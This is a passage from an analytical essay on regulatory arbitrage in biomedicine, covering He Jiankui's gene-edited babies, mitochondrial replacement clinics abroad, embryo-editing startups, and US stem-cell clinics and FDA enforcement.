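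The foreign participants complicate this reading. American rules would not have allowed the trial, so a scientist in the United States who took a real part in it would have been practising regulatory arbitrage, even if He Jiankui was not. The main candidate is Michael Deem, who was then at Rice University in Texas. Williams, in *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, relays a 2022 report that Deem regularly received data from the trial, including DNA sequences from the edited children's cells. The report rests on one unnamed source, and Deem denies it through his lawyers. Rice carried out an ethics investigation, and Deem has left the university. Arbitrage on his part is therefore possible but unproven.

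According to MIT Technology Review (2019), He Jiankui next hoped to open a business in China or Thailand that might attract elite customers from other countries, which one adviser called "genetic medical tourism". From August 2018 he met several times with John Zhang to discuss opening a clinic together in China. NextShark's *Chinese Scientist Behind Gene-Edited Babies Had Plans for ‘Designer Baby’ Clinic*, a second-hand summary of an investigation in the journal *Science*, adds that Thailand appealed because of its "friendlier regulatory climate". The plans were vague and collapsed when the births became public. Still, they suggest a sequence missing from the simple model of relocation, in which the first use happens illegally at home and arbitrage begins only after that use has produced a service to sell.

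Clinics abroad saw the commercial possibility too. STAT reported that a fertility clinic in Dubai emailed He on 5 December 2018, a week after he presented his work, to congratulate him and ask whether he could train its staff in embryo editing. Hou's *Fertility Clinics Sought Advice from Scientist Who CRISPRed Babies* reports that others asked as well. These enquiries are not evidence of further pregnancies, but they do show that some clinics were still interested in embryo editing despite near-universal condemnation from scientists.

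### How China closed the gap

He Jiankui had broken guidelines, but no criminal law mentioned embryo editing, so prosecutors charged him with illegal medical practice, which under Article 336 of the criminal code means providing medical services without a qualification. On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) reported that two colleagues from medical institutes in the province received lighter sentences. All three pleaded guilty.

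Lei and Qiu (2020), in *Chinese Bioethicists*, noted that the charge fitted the case poorly. The court blamed the defendants for using an unproven technique and exceeding the limits of research ethics, but Lei and Qiu say neither was illegal under China's civil or criminal law. They think the court may have been trying to fill this gap, and they praise it for that. Another weakness of the charge is that, if the crime was practising without a qualification, a licensed doctor who did the same thing might have had a defence.

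The sentence was also light by some standards. Liu writes that similar conduct carries a maximum prison term of ten years in Britain and twenty in France, and calls for a specific crime with a heavier penalty.

An amendment to Article 336 of China's Criminal Law, passed in December 2020 and in force from March 2021, made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, with up to seven years in prison in serious cases. The law applies to licensed doctors as well as people practising without a licence. In July 2024 the Ministry of Science and Technology issued an ethics guideline that bans all clinical research on editing eggs, sperm or embryos. Wei (2024), in *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as ‘irresponsible’*, quotes the guideline's conditions for reconsidering the ban: researchers must have understood the risks, benefits and alternatives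 and solved the problems of safety and efficacy, and society must broadly agree.

Those conditions make the guideline an example of deployment ordering, at least on paper, because they hold back clinical use only until safer methods and public agreement exist.

It is hard to tell how much the new law deters anyone. He Jiankui resumed his career in China after prison. He opened a laboratory in Beijing and talked of developing affordable gene therapies for rare diseases, starting with a muscle-wasting condition, according to Fortune (2023). Such therapies change the patient's cells but not those of descendants, so they fall outside the ban.

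### Mitochondrial replacement across the US-Mexico border

Zhang's case is an example of relocation. His patients were a couple from Jordan who had lost several pregnancies and two children to mitochondrial disease. A mother passes on her mitochondria through the egg, and if enough of them are faulty, her child can fall ill even though she is healthy. Zhang's team used maternal spindle transfer. They moved the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg into a donor egg with healthy mitochondria and no nuclear DNA of its own, then fertilised the donor egg.

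The team did this, the difficult part of the procedure, in New York, then shipped the embryos to the clinic's branch in Guadalajara, Mexico. The mother had the embryo transfer there and returned to New York, where she gave birth to a boy. An ethics board at the Mexican branch had approved the procedure, but no US board had. *New Scientist* broke the news in September 2016.

American law explains why the work went abroad. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats a modified embryo as a medical product that needs its permission. Since 2015, Congress has barred the agency, through a condition in its budget, from considering applications to start a pregnancy with such an embryo. The US National Academies recommended in 2016 that careful trials of mitochondrial replacement be allowed, at first only with male embryos, because men do not pass on their mitochondria. The budget condition blocked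 those trials indefinitely.

Zhang already had a clinic in Mexico, so moving there required little more than shipping frozen embryos and having the patient travel. In 2017 his team published a paper reporting that the transfer between eggs had taken place in New York. Four months later, in August, the FDA sent him a letter listing the rules he had broken. The FDA named no specific sanctions, and Johnson and Bowman knew of no further action.

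Mexico had some relevant rules, although a member of the team had told reporters that it had "no rules". Two legal scholars, César Palacios-González and María de Jesús Medina-Arellano, found that federal regulations allowed research on assisted reproduction only to treat infertility that could not be solved otherwise. Zhang's patients wanted to avoid a disease, so a Mexican regulator might have had grounds to object. Jalisco, the state where Guadalajara lies, also protects human life from fertilisation, which could rule out versions of the technique that discard a fertilised egg, though spindle transfer doesn't discard one. But they concluded that neither set of rules applied to the clinic, because its staff had done the regulated part of the work in another country.

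Splitting the procedure between countries thus exploited a gap in Mexican law and also created a new one, because Mexico could not regulate the manipulation of the egg and the FDA could not regulate the pregnancy. The FDA had jurisdiction over the work in New York but used it only after the baby was born and the clinic had published the details. *Towards a Global Germline Ethics?* (2021) describes Zhang as pre-empting the regulatory process, which seems fair.

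### Ukraine, Greece and the British comparison

The second known birth came in January 2017 at the Nadiya Clinic in Kyiv. With a professional society's approval, its doctors used pronuclear transfer, which moves the DNA after fertilisation, to treat a woman with infertility. Ukraine required clinics to have licences but had no rule on mitochondrial replacement, and its officials made no clear effort to extend existing rules to it.

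The clinic then joined with Zhang's team to sell the treatment for about $8,000 to Ukrainians and $15,000 to foreigners. At least one foreign patient, a Swede, became pregnant. The bioethics commission of Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences approved a five-year trial in December 2018, almost two years after the first birth. It told Johnson and Bowman that the main obstacle was uncertainty about the effect on a child's health, and that nobody could resolve this without doing the experiment on consenting patients.

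The best argument for a permissive jurisdiction is that other countries can learn from its results, and this is partly right. In 2019 the clinic's team reported that the technique did nothing to help older women become pregnant, and recommended against offering it to them for this purpose. Doctors everywhere can use that result. But the customers had paid to take part in an experiment, and the child, who bears the risk, cannot consent to it. By August 2021 the team had published no peer-reviewed report on its trial. Zhang's first case produced even less evidence. His team reported that the boy was healthy at seven months, but his parents have declined further tests of his mitochondria unless there is a medical benefit. Other countries can learn from a permissive one only if its clinics keep and publish records, and a clinic that exists to avoid oversight has little reason to do so.

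The Greek case is better in this respect. Embryotools, a Spanish company, wanted to test spindle transfer as an infertility treatment. Under Spanish law it would have needed a favourable report from a national commission and then permission from regional health authorities. It chose to work with a clinic in Athens instead, and suggested that it would apply in Spain after a successful trial. Greece's regulator approved the trial in 2016, a few days before the news of Zhang's baby. The clinic reported its first birth in April 2019, and by October 2020 the trial had produced six pregnancies and at least five births among 25 participants.

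The Greek trial was regulatory arbitrage, but a public authority reviewed it in advance, and the researchers registered it publicly and reported the results. Greece's national bioethics commission recommended against such trials in 2017. Still, calling both the Greek and Mexican cases "offshore" hides a large difference in supervision.

Britain had started earlier than any of these countries. Parliament foresaw mitochondrial replacement in a 2008 amendment to its fertility law and, after long consultation, made it legal to license the technique in 2015.

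| Route | Permission | First known birth |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Mexico | Ethics board at the clinic's Mexican branch; none in the US | Announced September 2016 |
| Ukraine | Professional society; national academy's approval in December 2018 | January 2017 |
| Greece, with a Spanish company | National regulator, 2016 | April 2019 |
| Britain | Legal from 2015; first licence March 2017 | None known by early 2021 |

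When Johnson and Bowman wrote, they knew of no patient who had received the treatment at the licensed British centre. Offshore clinics were already more than four years ahead, and the final gap can only be longer. Although Britain was the first country to pass a law designed to permit the technique, at least three other groups used it sooner. The law allowed British doctors to proceed after 2015, but licensing a centre and preparing to treat patients safely took time. The offshore clinics skipped much of this work or did it afterwards.

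Only the earliest row determines the date of first deployment. The British safeguards protected British patients but did not change when the world's first such child was born. Few people were exposed, however. The births that Johnson and Bowman report add up to at least 15 children across the three offshore routes in about four years. Because the risk falls on the children, an ordering that holds back everyone except these few families has mostly worked.

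Patients also had more reason to want mitochondrial replacement than embryo editing. It offered Zhang's patients a healthy child of their own after repeated losses, while He's edits offered his patients almost nothing beyond existing treatment. This difference plausibly explains why mitochondrial replacement led to several relocations and embryo editing to a single secret experiment.

### The scientist who stopped

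Denis Rebrikov, a Russian molecular biologist, seemed likely to follow He. In June 2019 he told *Nature* that he intended to implant embryos with edits to CCR5, the gene He had targeted. Rebrikov planned to treat women with HIV who did not respond to medication, and argued that this was more ethical than He's experiment because the edit might protect the fetus from infection during pregnancy. By July he had turned to inherited deafness and was in touch with at least one couple. Rebrikov repeatedly said that he would ask the government for approval, but at least once hinted that he might go ahead before receiving it if he could reduce the risks.

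Russia had no law on embryo editing, only a 2012 order listing the fertility procedures clinics could use. In October 2019 the health ministry decided that it could not approve editing because the order did not mention it. Johnson and Bowman observe that this did not specifically make the practice unlawful. Still, Rebrikov said he would not proceed without approval. He said he was disappointed and would continue laboratory work to collect data on safety.

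Rebrikov's case is evidence against the idea that one willing scientist is enough for embryo editing to go ahead. Rebrikov had a technique, a publicly stated intention and at least one interested couple, but a fairly improvised reading of an old order stopped him. Rebrikov did not announce a move to a country without such an order. He Jiankui's prison sentence cannot explain Rebrikov's restraint, because the court passed it two months later, although Rebrikov would have known about the investigation and the outcry.

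The case is weaker as evidence that rules generally hold. Rebrikov announced his plans in a leading scientific journal, which gave the ministry months to respond. A regulator can stop someone that open with a letter, but it first has to find someone who hides his plans, as He Jiankui did. Rebrikov may also have stopped partly because the method was not ready, in which case the ministry only confirmed a delay that the science already required. He also kept working towards an application, so he had accepted a delay, not a permanent ban.

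No further births from edited embryos have been reported with enough evidence to verify them. Johnson and Bowman counted a single use of heritable genome editing, resulting in three children, as of 2022. Accounts of the field in 2026 still treat He's experiment as the precedent. *Human genome editing*, published in 2020, treats it as the act of a rogue scientist, and nothing since has contradicted that. Eight years is a long time without a second confirmed case, given that the basic tools are cheap and widely available.

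Other attempts to produce gene-edited children may have gone unreported. The public learned of the twins only when the journalist Antonio Regalado broke the story in November 2018, and a clinic aware of He's imprisonment would have good reason to keep quiet. Even the known births are poorly documented. Several journals rejected He's paper, and Wang and Yang could not draw firm conclusions from the data He presented publicly. The Chinese court confirmed that the three children exist, but outside scientists have not been able to check exactly what the editing did to them.

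### The new companies and better tools

In 2025 the impetus for embryo editing moved from lone scientists to investors. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* (April 2026) names three American-linked startups that reporters had described in 2025 as considering embryo editing for use in pregnancies: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 because of what its co-founder Cathy Tie called "co-founder conflict", and Tie set up a successor, Origin Genomics.

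Origin has said the most about where it works and what it wants. In September 2026 Tie showed NPR around the company's laboratory in New York, where staff test editing tools on stem cells taken from donated embryos (*This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy*). Tie hopes to produce enough data to persuade Congress to lift the ban on the FDA considering such experiments, and to persuade regulators in other countries. This plan seeks to change the rules, and applying openly to a foreign regulator would resemble the Greek trial more than the Mexican one. Tie also promises to move slowly, with independent oversight.

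Tie's other statements sound more urgent. In a debate at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, she argued for going ahead with heritable editing now, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking a closer look at recent reporting on gene-edited embryos*. That group campaigns against heritable editing, so its summary may be unsympathetic. In an autumn 2026 article in *Trends in Genetics*, she asked for public money and new regulatory routes to clinical use, according to *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie* on the Italian site TecnoAndroid. NPR also notes that she was personally involved with He after his release. She says he has no part in Origin.

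Much less is firmly established about the other two companies, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio. The evidence that they want to create pregnancies comes from press reports, which are a weaker basis for predicting their behaviour than a published plan or an application to a regulator. Lucas Harrington, co-founder of San Francisco-based Preventive, estimated in 2024, before starting the company, that editing an embryo might cost as little as a few thousand dollars, compared with millions for many gene therapies given after birth. If he is right, the cost of equipping a clinic abroad would not be much of an obstacle.

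Undark reports signs that the startups could try to undo the American restriction or avoid it by offering their services in countries with laxer laws. Alta Charo, a law professor and bioethicist, told NPR that she feared "genome-editing tourism". These informed predictions about the companies as a group don't show that any one of them has decided to move.

#### What base editing changes

Results announced in June 2026 made the companies' case easier to argue. Base editing, a newer form of CRISPR, changes a single letter of DNA without the break in both strands that He's method relied on. Hunt, in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, describes two studies that used it on human embryos donated for research. Kathy Niakan's team at Cambridge, publishing in *Nature* on 25 June, used it to find out what the gene NANOG does in early development. Dieter Egli's team at Columbia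 University edited two genes in newly fertilised eggs, one that regulates cholesterol and one that encodes fetal haemoglobin. Both teams found that the technique made chromosome damage less likely.

Both also found the problems that Wang and Yang had worried about in 2019. In some embryos the edit reached only some of the cells, and in some it altered genes the researchers had not meant to change. Egli says clinical use remains a long way off. The Hastings Center's *Off Target* criticised his team for releasing its results before peer review, arguing that the publicity made embryo editing appear safer and more inevitable than the evidence supports. The criticism is about how quickly the results were publicised as much as whether they are right, since investors and patients can act on a headline long before a regulator has finished reading the data.

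Base editing is a safety technology in Sandbrink and colleagues' terms, because it modifies the risky technology itself. In a sensible order of deployment, researchers would have developed it, or something better, before anyone attempted a pregnancy. He Jiankui instead used a cruder tool about eight years ago to edit the embryos that became three children, and the safer version is still not ready.

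Better editing tools also give clinics more reason to move abroad. As long as editing was likely to damage chromosomes, a clinic gained little by going abroad to avoid a long wait, since most parents would not have wanted the product. If the remaining errors become rare, clinics will gain more by skipping the wait, which in the United States will last as long as Congress keeps renewing the budget condition. Mitochondrial replacement was in this position in 2016, when Zhang's team shipped its embryos to Guadalajara.

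There is reason to expect fewer customers this time, because couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can usually have their embryos screened and choose a healthy one instead. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, told TecnoAndroid's source that editing would help only "a fraction of a fraction of a fraction" of them. Screening fails some people. Nicole and Asaf Ezra, who spoke to NPR, have been through several rounds of fertility treatment to avoid passing on a mutation that causes bowel cancer. They obtained one healthy embryo but lost the pregnancy. They have since invested in Origin and donated three affected embryos to its research.

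An American company that wanted to repeat Zhang's route would also face the position the FDA took in 2017. The agency considers the modified embryo itself subject to regulation, so it claimed authority over Zhang even though the pregnancy began in Mexico. A company that edited embryos in New York or San Francisco and sent them abroad would still fall under FDA jurisdiction unless it moved its laboratory abroad as well as its patients. How much this matters depends on how the FDA would respond, and the only precedent is the letter it sent Zhang.

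## Stem-cell clinics and zones for experimental treatment

The FDA sent John Zhang a letter, but it sued a group of Californian stem-cell clinics in 2018 and was still pursuing the case in 2026. Like many competitors, the group sold unapproved treatments inside the United States for years, while clinics in Mexico, Panama and China sold similar ones to patients who travelled there.

Stem cells can develop into more specialised cells. Doctors have long used them in bone-marrow transplants, a proven treatment. Stem-cell clinics also offer them for many other conditions, from sore knees to autism, without convincing evidence from controlled trials.

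### What the clinics sell

The appeal ruling in the Californian case, the Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. California Stem Cell Treatment Center* (2024), describes the group's product. A doctor removes fat from the patient by liposuction, spins it to separate out the blood, and adds enzymes for half an hour to break down the structure that holds the cells in place. More spinning, washing and filtering leaves a concentrated mixture of cell debris and cells, including some stem cells. The doctor injects this into a knee, for example, or drips it into a vein. Some patients get the mixture back the same day, while for others a cell bank first multiplies the cells.

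The group advertised the mixture for dozens of conditions, including cancer, asthma and Alzheimer's disease. One treatment typically cost $8,900 and a package of twelve cost $41,500. Patients paid for these themselves because insurers would not. The group treated thousands of people and also ran a network of other doctors, who bought its cell-separating machine for about $30,000 and agreed to follow its methods and pricing guidelines.

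Other clinics use donated umbilical cords, placentas or amniotic fluid, and the product may not contain what the seller claims. *FT*, the Romanian outlet Antena 3's account of a 2026 Financial Times investigation, reports that researchers tested six commercial cord products that year and found practically no living cells in any of them. A Los Angeles clinic told a reporter posing as a patient that cells from donated cords and placentas would cost $18,450. The clinic described its main product as 20% stem cells, although a 2021 study that included this product had also found practically no living cells.

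Even a product full of living cells may have little effect. Many clinics sell "mesenchymal stem cells", a category introduced by the biologist Arnold Caplan. Sleeboom-Faulkner (2025), in *Regulatory Immunity and Immune Tolerance in Regenerative Medicine*, notes that Caplan is now among the scientists who argue that these are not stem cells. Researchers she interviewed in China disagreed about why the cells seemed to help somewhat, but generally thought that the benefits lasted six months at most.

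#### How they find patients

Clinics advertise directly to patients, mostly online. *Weighing up the evidence used by direct-to-consumer stem cell businesses*, a study of clinic websites in the American Southwest, found that the clinics seldom cite randomised trials and rely more on evidence that has some scientific basis but is open to dispute. For autism treatments, for example, several clinics cite an early Duke University study in which 25 autistic children seemed to improve after infusions of cord cells. A later trial with 180 children found no significant improvement in the main symptoms compared with a placebo, according to The Week's *Unproven, experimental stem cell treatments for autistic children are on the rise*.

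Some clinics also hold stand-alone events that they call educational seminars. *The Stem Cell Hard Sell*, a stem-cell researcher's first-hand account of one, describes them as an effective way to sign up customers.

Clinics abroad benefit from famous patients. Joe Rogan and Kim Kardashian have praised treatments they had in Mexico and Panama, where authorised clinics can legally provide them, and the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has said a treatment in Antigua helped him enormously. Parents of autistic children have travelled as far as Abu Dhabi. The journey costs such patients little compared with the treatment.

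### Counting the American clinics

In 2016 the bioethicist Leigh Turner and the stem-cell researcher Paul Knoepfler searched the internet for American companies that advertised stem-cell treatments to the public. They found 351 companies with 570 clinics. MinnPost's *Hundreds of U.S. clinics promote unproven stem cell therapies* (2016) reported that Turner and Knoepfler thought these numbers were probably too low.

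Five years later the numbers were much higher. *The American stem cell sell in 2021* (Turner, 2021) reports that 1,480 businesses were advertising the treatments at 2,754 clinics by the end of March 2021. Turner repeated his searches throughout the period, scanned Google Maps, set up alerts for new businesses and read what each company offered on its website.

The fourfold rise in businesses overstates how fast the trade grew, because part of it came from better searching. But Turner also found many announcements of new clinics and of existing businesses adding stem cells to their services. He told RAPS (*In US, unlicensed stem cell clinic numbers keep climbing*) that new entrants far outnumbered the businesses that had left because of FDA enforcement.

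The totals are uncertain for other reasons too. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Harms Linked to Unapproved Stem Cell Interventions* (2021) put the number of clinics at more than 700, about a quarter of Turner's figure for the same year. Turner counted businesses by their advertising, which is a poor guide to how many patients each one treats. Only 23% of the businesses he counted presented themselves mainly as stem-cell or regenerative-medicine clinics. The rest included pain clinics, podiatrists, chiropractors and spas, some of which may give very few injections. *Characterizing Direct-to-Consumer Stem Cell Businesses in the Southwest United States* (Frow, Brafman and colleagues, 2019) also found that businesses differed in how much they focused on stem cells.

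Still, the United States appears to have more of these clinics than any other country, including countries that were once the main destinations for stem-cell tourism. Some patients travel there from abroad. Mother Jones' *RFK Jr. wants to end the “war” on unproven treatments* (2026) describes a man from Toronto who paid a Florida clinic $28,000 to treat his inherited eye disease and got no benefit.

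American law requires trials and approval for most of these products, yet businesses saw little need to leave because they could sell them at home immediately with little risk of punishment. This weakens the idea that strict rules push a trade abroad.

### How a treatment avoids approval as a drug

The FDA regulates drugs, while the states license doctors and oversee medical practice. A clinic that can present its product as part of an operation therefore escapes the requirement for trials. The Congressional Research Service's *Ninth Circuit Rules on FDA Regulation of HCT/Ps* (2025) sets out the FDA's three levels of control over human cells and tissue:

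| What happens to the tissue | What the FDA requires |
|---|---|
| Processing changes it substantially, or the doctor gives it a new function | Approval before sale, normally with clinical trials |
| It is only "minimally manipulated", keeps its original basic function and meets some other conditions | Registration and controls against infection |
| A surgeon removes it and returns it to the same patient in the same operation | Nothing |

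The system has a sensible purpose, since a surgeon who moves a piece of vein within a patient's body should not need to run a drug trial. But a clinic can save years of work by persuading a court that its product belongs in the next, less regulated category.

The Californian group claimed the exemption in the bottom row, arguing that its doctors removed stem cells and put the same cells back, often in a single visit. The FDA replied that the doctors removed fat and put back something else. After a seven-day trial, a district judge agreed with the clinics and also held that the mixture was not a drug.

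The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed both findings on 27 September 2024. The law defines a drug as any article intended to treat disease or affect the body, and the clinics' advertisements showed that intention. To decide whether the surgical exemption applied, the court compared what the clinics put back into the patient with the whole tissue they had removed. The exemption exists because returning unaltered tissue adds little to the ordinary risks of surgery, and that reason does not apply to cells separated with enzymes. The clinics also argued that the FDA was interfering in medical practice, which the court had already rejected as an argument in the case of a doctor who reused single-use equipment.

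The boundary between the upper two rows remains in dispute. In *Dynamic Stem Cell Therapy* (2026), a February warning letter to a Nevada clinic, the FDA argued that turning an umbilical cord into an injection is more than minimal manipulation, because a cord is a tube. A month later, a federal judge in Missouri rejected the agency's reasoning about a different cord product, which the maker had sliced lengthwise. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Hands Major Win To Tissue Product Manufacturers*, the judge held that the FDA had considered only what the tissue did for the donor, not what it might do for the recipient, such as cushioning. He ordered the agency to reconsider.

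This ruling may not help the Nevada clinic, because slicing a cord changes it less than making it injectable does. But the ruling gives other companies a reason to challenge the FDA. If a company successfully argues that its product belongs in a less strictly regulated category, the effect is much the same as taking the product to a country with looser rules, but the company doesn't have to move.

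### Injuries at home and abroad

*Vision Loss after Intravitreal Injection of Autologous “Stem Cells” for AMD* (Kuriyan, Albini and colleagues, 2017) describes three women with macular degeneration, an eye disease that destroys central vision. A Florida clinic injected cells from their own fat into their eyes, and all three suffered severe vision loss in both eyes. *Unregulated Stem-Cell Therapy Causes Severe Vision Loss for Three Florida Women* (Foundation Fighting Blindness, 2017) adds that each woman had paid $5,000 and had seen well enough to drive before the injections.

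Doris Tyler, who had the same disease, paid $8,900 in 2016 for treatment at a Georgia clinic in the Californian group's network. One retina detached within about a month and the other soon after, and by December she was permanently blind. She sued, and the case was settled.

The Pew Charitable Trusts' *FDA Must Stamp Out Sales of Illegal Regenerative Medicine Products* (2021) reported more than 300 injured patients. Later press accounts of Pew's research give 330 to 360 incidents between 2004 and 2020, and Antena 3 mentions 20 reported deaths. The true number is probably higher, because clinics have little reason to report their own failures. But nobody knows how many people had the treatments, so these figures cannot show the average risk of an injection.

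In 2022, three patients from Colorado and Arizona went to three clinics in Mexico for injections of donated embryonic stem cells and came home with infections. One developed meningitis after an injection into her spinal canal, and the other two had infected joints. Nguyen, Hasan and colleagues, in *Notes from the Field*, identified the cause as *Mycobacterium abscessus*, a bacterium resistant to many drugs. They sequenced bacteria from two of the patients and found a difference of only one letter in the part of the genome they compared. Because the clinics were 167 miles apart, the investigators suspected a shared source, such as the cells or the equipment.

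Colorado's health department contacted the clinics but got no reply, and it could not identify the product. All three patients were still under treatment in March 2024, well over a year after their injections.

The three infections show that a country loses oversight when its patients travel for treatment, though they do not prove that Mexican clinics are more dangerous than American ones. American doctors had to treat the infections, but American officials could not inspect the clinics. In California, FDA inspectors could enter the premises, and Tyler could sue the company behind the network at home.

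### Eight years of enforcement

The FDA inspected the Californian clinics in 2017, sued in 2018 and won on appeal in 2024. The Supreme Court refused to hear the clinics' appeal on 14 October 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *California Stem Cell Treatment Center, Inc. v. United States*, 2025). The agency did not obtain a permanent injunction until 2026 (Foong, *At last*, 2026).

The case matters for other companies too. The Niche's *FDA secures major win as SCOTUS lets stem cell clinic ruling stand* (2025) estimates that perhaps 300 firms had been selling injections of cells from fat, possibly in all 50 states. Two other federal appeals courts had already ruled for the FDA on similar treatments, so a clinic that now claims the surgical exemption has a weak legal argument.

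The FDA gave stem-cell businesses until 31 May 2021 to find out whether their products needed approval and either seek it or stop selling. Turner reports that few companies used the time to consult the agency, while many new ones entered the market. The FDA enforced the rules selectively during this period. It obtained an injunction against a Florida company, issued 14 warning letters and 24 other formal letters, and wrote to about 400 further businesses to say that it had noticed their advertising. The 38 formal letters amount to roughly one for every 39 businesses in Turner's count. Most of the businesses continued operating after the period ended.

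The Financial Times found the same pattern in 2026. Many clinics that had received warnings put up new websites or softened their wording and continued much as before. Turner told the paper that the market had grown even though regulators had become more active, but he had not yet published new figures.

The politics now favour the clinics. Kennedy, whose department includes the FDA, has promised to end what he calls the agency's "war" on alternative medicine, in which he includes stem cells. The FDA still warned the Nevada clinic in February 2026, so *The Week* was wrong to report later that year that the agency had not acted for 18 months. In August the FDA sent another letter, *R3 Medical Companies* (2026), to a business in Arizona. But a letter gives a clinic little reason to change unless it expects a lawsuit to follow.

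A state that loosens its own rules for doctors cannot protect clinics from a determined federal regulator, because federal drug law still applies. The Ninth Circuit notes that shipping a single ingredient across a state line is enough to bring a product under the relevant part of that law. If the federal government chooses not to enforce it, however, differences between states matter much more, and patients could travel to the most permissive state without a passport.

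### Places that want the business

Governments sometimes tolerate or encourage this trade because it brings in money and scientific prestige, and China both tolerated and encouraged it. *Regulatory Capacity Building* (Sleeboom-Faulkner, 2025) draws on more than fifty visits to Chinese laboratories, hospitals and companies between 2006 and 2015.

In 2009, China's health ministry ordered clinics to stop using stem-cell treatments by the end of October unless they had applied for or passed a review. Many for-profit clinics and some hospitals kept selling the treatments. In 2012, the ministry gave institutions six months to correct their practices, and clinical research in most academic hospitals almost stopped. Rules issued in 2015 treated most stem-cell products as pharmaceuticals and allowed only the highest-ranked hospitals to run trials.

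Military hospitals could avoid these rules because they answered to the Central Military Commission, not the health ministry, which made them almost a separate jurisdiction inside the country. A hospital of the armed police in Beijing had treated thousands of patients with neural stem cells since 2003, including foreigners from twenty countries. After 2015, some military hospitals continued to offer unauthorised treatments through small private clinics on their premises. Beike, a Shenzhen company that attracted much of the foreign criticism of stem-cell tourism, gave 25,000 unauthorised treatments in its first ten years.

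The rules hurt the elite state laboratories most, because they depended on government funding and had to obey. This resembles the race in which a safety requirement slows only the careful team. When a strict rule has large exemptions, the treatments may end up being provided by the people least interested in testing them.

A government can also deliberately adopt looser rules, approving a treatment provisionally once it looks safe, letting hospitals charge for it and requiring proof of benefit later. It can limit this arrangement to one district and a few selected hospitals. Charging for an experimental treatment is not in itself a sign of fraud. Sleeboom-Faulkner notes that Japan lets patients pay the basic costs of new drugs that its regulator has not yet approved, and that American rules allow companies to charge for some investigational drugs.

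These designs have an advantage over a clinic that hides from inspectors, because a regulator knows who is treating whom. Their weakness is that the district may already depend on the industry by the time the proof fails to arrive. Tianjin, which built a cluster of stem-cell companies from 2000, shows some of the difficulty. Local government put more than 10 billion yuan into the technology park that housed the city's cord-blood bank, and about fifty hospitals supplied the bank. The scientist behind several of the companies was also a national regulator. Sleeboom-Faulkner found that these connections made oversight hard, since closing one part of the network could disrupt the others.

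Rich countries also compete. In 2013, written evidence to Britain's House of Lords recommended supporting regenerative medicine to replace jobs that the drug industry might move to Asia, and praised the government's efforts to lower regulatory barriers. Sleeboom-Faulkner argues that wealthy countries can tolerate violations at home because their reputation protects them, while criticising poorer countries for doing the same. Turner's count of American clinics supports this argument.

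But competition has not pushed every country towards weaker rules. Governments in Hungary, the Netherlands, Germany, Ireland and Belize have closed clinics, and in January 2026 India's Supreme Court ruled that doctors could not use stem cells as a clinical treatment for autism.

### The case for earlier access

Defenders of earlier access first point to how long the normal route takes. A British stem-cell treatment for heart failure took 20 years of research to reach the final stage of trials, according to Antena 3. Someone with a progressive disease may not be able to wait that long, and may reasonably accept a risk that a regulator would refuse on behalf of the average patient. Where ordinary health care is poor, an experimental treatment may be the best care available. Defenders can also argue that a patient's own cells seem less worrying than a new chemical.

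This is a good argument for access to treatments that might work, but a much weaker one for the products clinics sell. An injection with no living cells does not give patients earlier access to stem-cell therapy. A patient's own cells are not necessarily safe either, as the harm to the women in Florida shows.

The claim that everyone learns from early use has even less support. The Californian group called its work "patient-funded investigational research" and had its affiliates share data, yet FDA inspectors found that it had not properly documented adverse events. Turner points out that clinics also draw patients away from real trials, which matters most for rare diseases, where researchers struggle to find enough participants. Bone-marrow transplants are a poor precedent for the clinics. Patients died in the early trials and the treatment now saves lives, but doctors needed decades of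 trials to learn how to do it safely.

Local benefit is harder to judge. Clinics bring income to their owners and to the places where they operate, and Tianjin gained an industry, but some of the harm occurs elsewhere. Shane Goddard, a Tennessee man with an old spinal injury, paid a clinic in Mexico $15,695 for an injection in 2022 and then developed an abscess that pressed on his spinal cord. The clinic kept the money, but he spent six weeks in hospital and still cannot use his hands.

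A more promising industry proposal, discussed at an FDA workshop in February 2025, would divide the products that now need full approval into low-risk and medium-risk groups, with different requirements for evidence. This could shorten the wait for simple treatments without abandoning trials. It is uncertain whether companies would use it, since few asked the FDA for advice when they had the chance before 2021.

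### When the patient bears the risk

A stem-cell injection does not endanger people who never had one, so the number of people exposed is what matters, as with mitochondrial replacement. That number is far larger for stem-cell treatments, since Beike alone gave 25,000 of them.

The argument for leaving patients free to choose also assumes that they know what they are choosing, and many do not. The reporter in Los Angeles was told that the risks were very small, but not that the treatment was unproven or that selling it was illegal. Some patients cannot choose at all. Clinics in Florida and Texas have treated autistic children as young as 18 months, whose parents accepted the risk for them.

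Clinics that draw patients away from trials also harm other people indirectly, because they delay knowledge of which treatments work. The protective technology (A) in this case is mostly that knowledge, so early use of the treatments (B) can delay A even when each injection endangers only the person who receives it.

Stricter rules abroad would help some of these patients, including the three who came home from Mexico with infections. Those rules would not affect the clinics that Turner counted in the United States, where the rules were already strict but there were too few inspections and lawsuits.

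## Statistical studies: how much research and industry moves

Turner's count of American stem-cell clinics shows that a trade can grow at home under strict rules, but not how many clinics would have gone abroad if the FDA had enforced those rules. To estimate how much a rule moves people, researchers need to compare places with different rules or the years before and after a sudden change. Gene editing allows both comparisons, because countries regulate it differently and because CRISPR, which is much cheaper and more accurate than earlier tools, arrived in 2012.

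### Gene researchers after CRISPR

In the working paper *Innovation and Interdependence*, O'Brien-Udry and Pratt (2024) used that arrival to test whether scientists move to countries with looser rules. They expected a breakthrough to speed up regulatory arbitrage if it raises the reward for being early, national rules differ and people are free to move. Governments sometimes remove that freedom, as the United States did after the Second World War when it imposed travel controls on scientists who knew how to build nuclear weapons.

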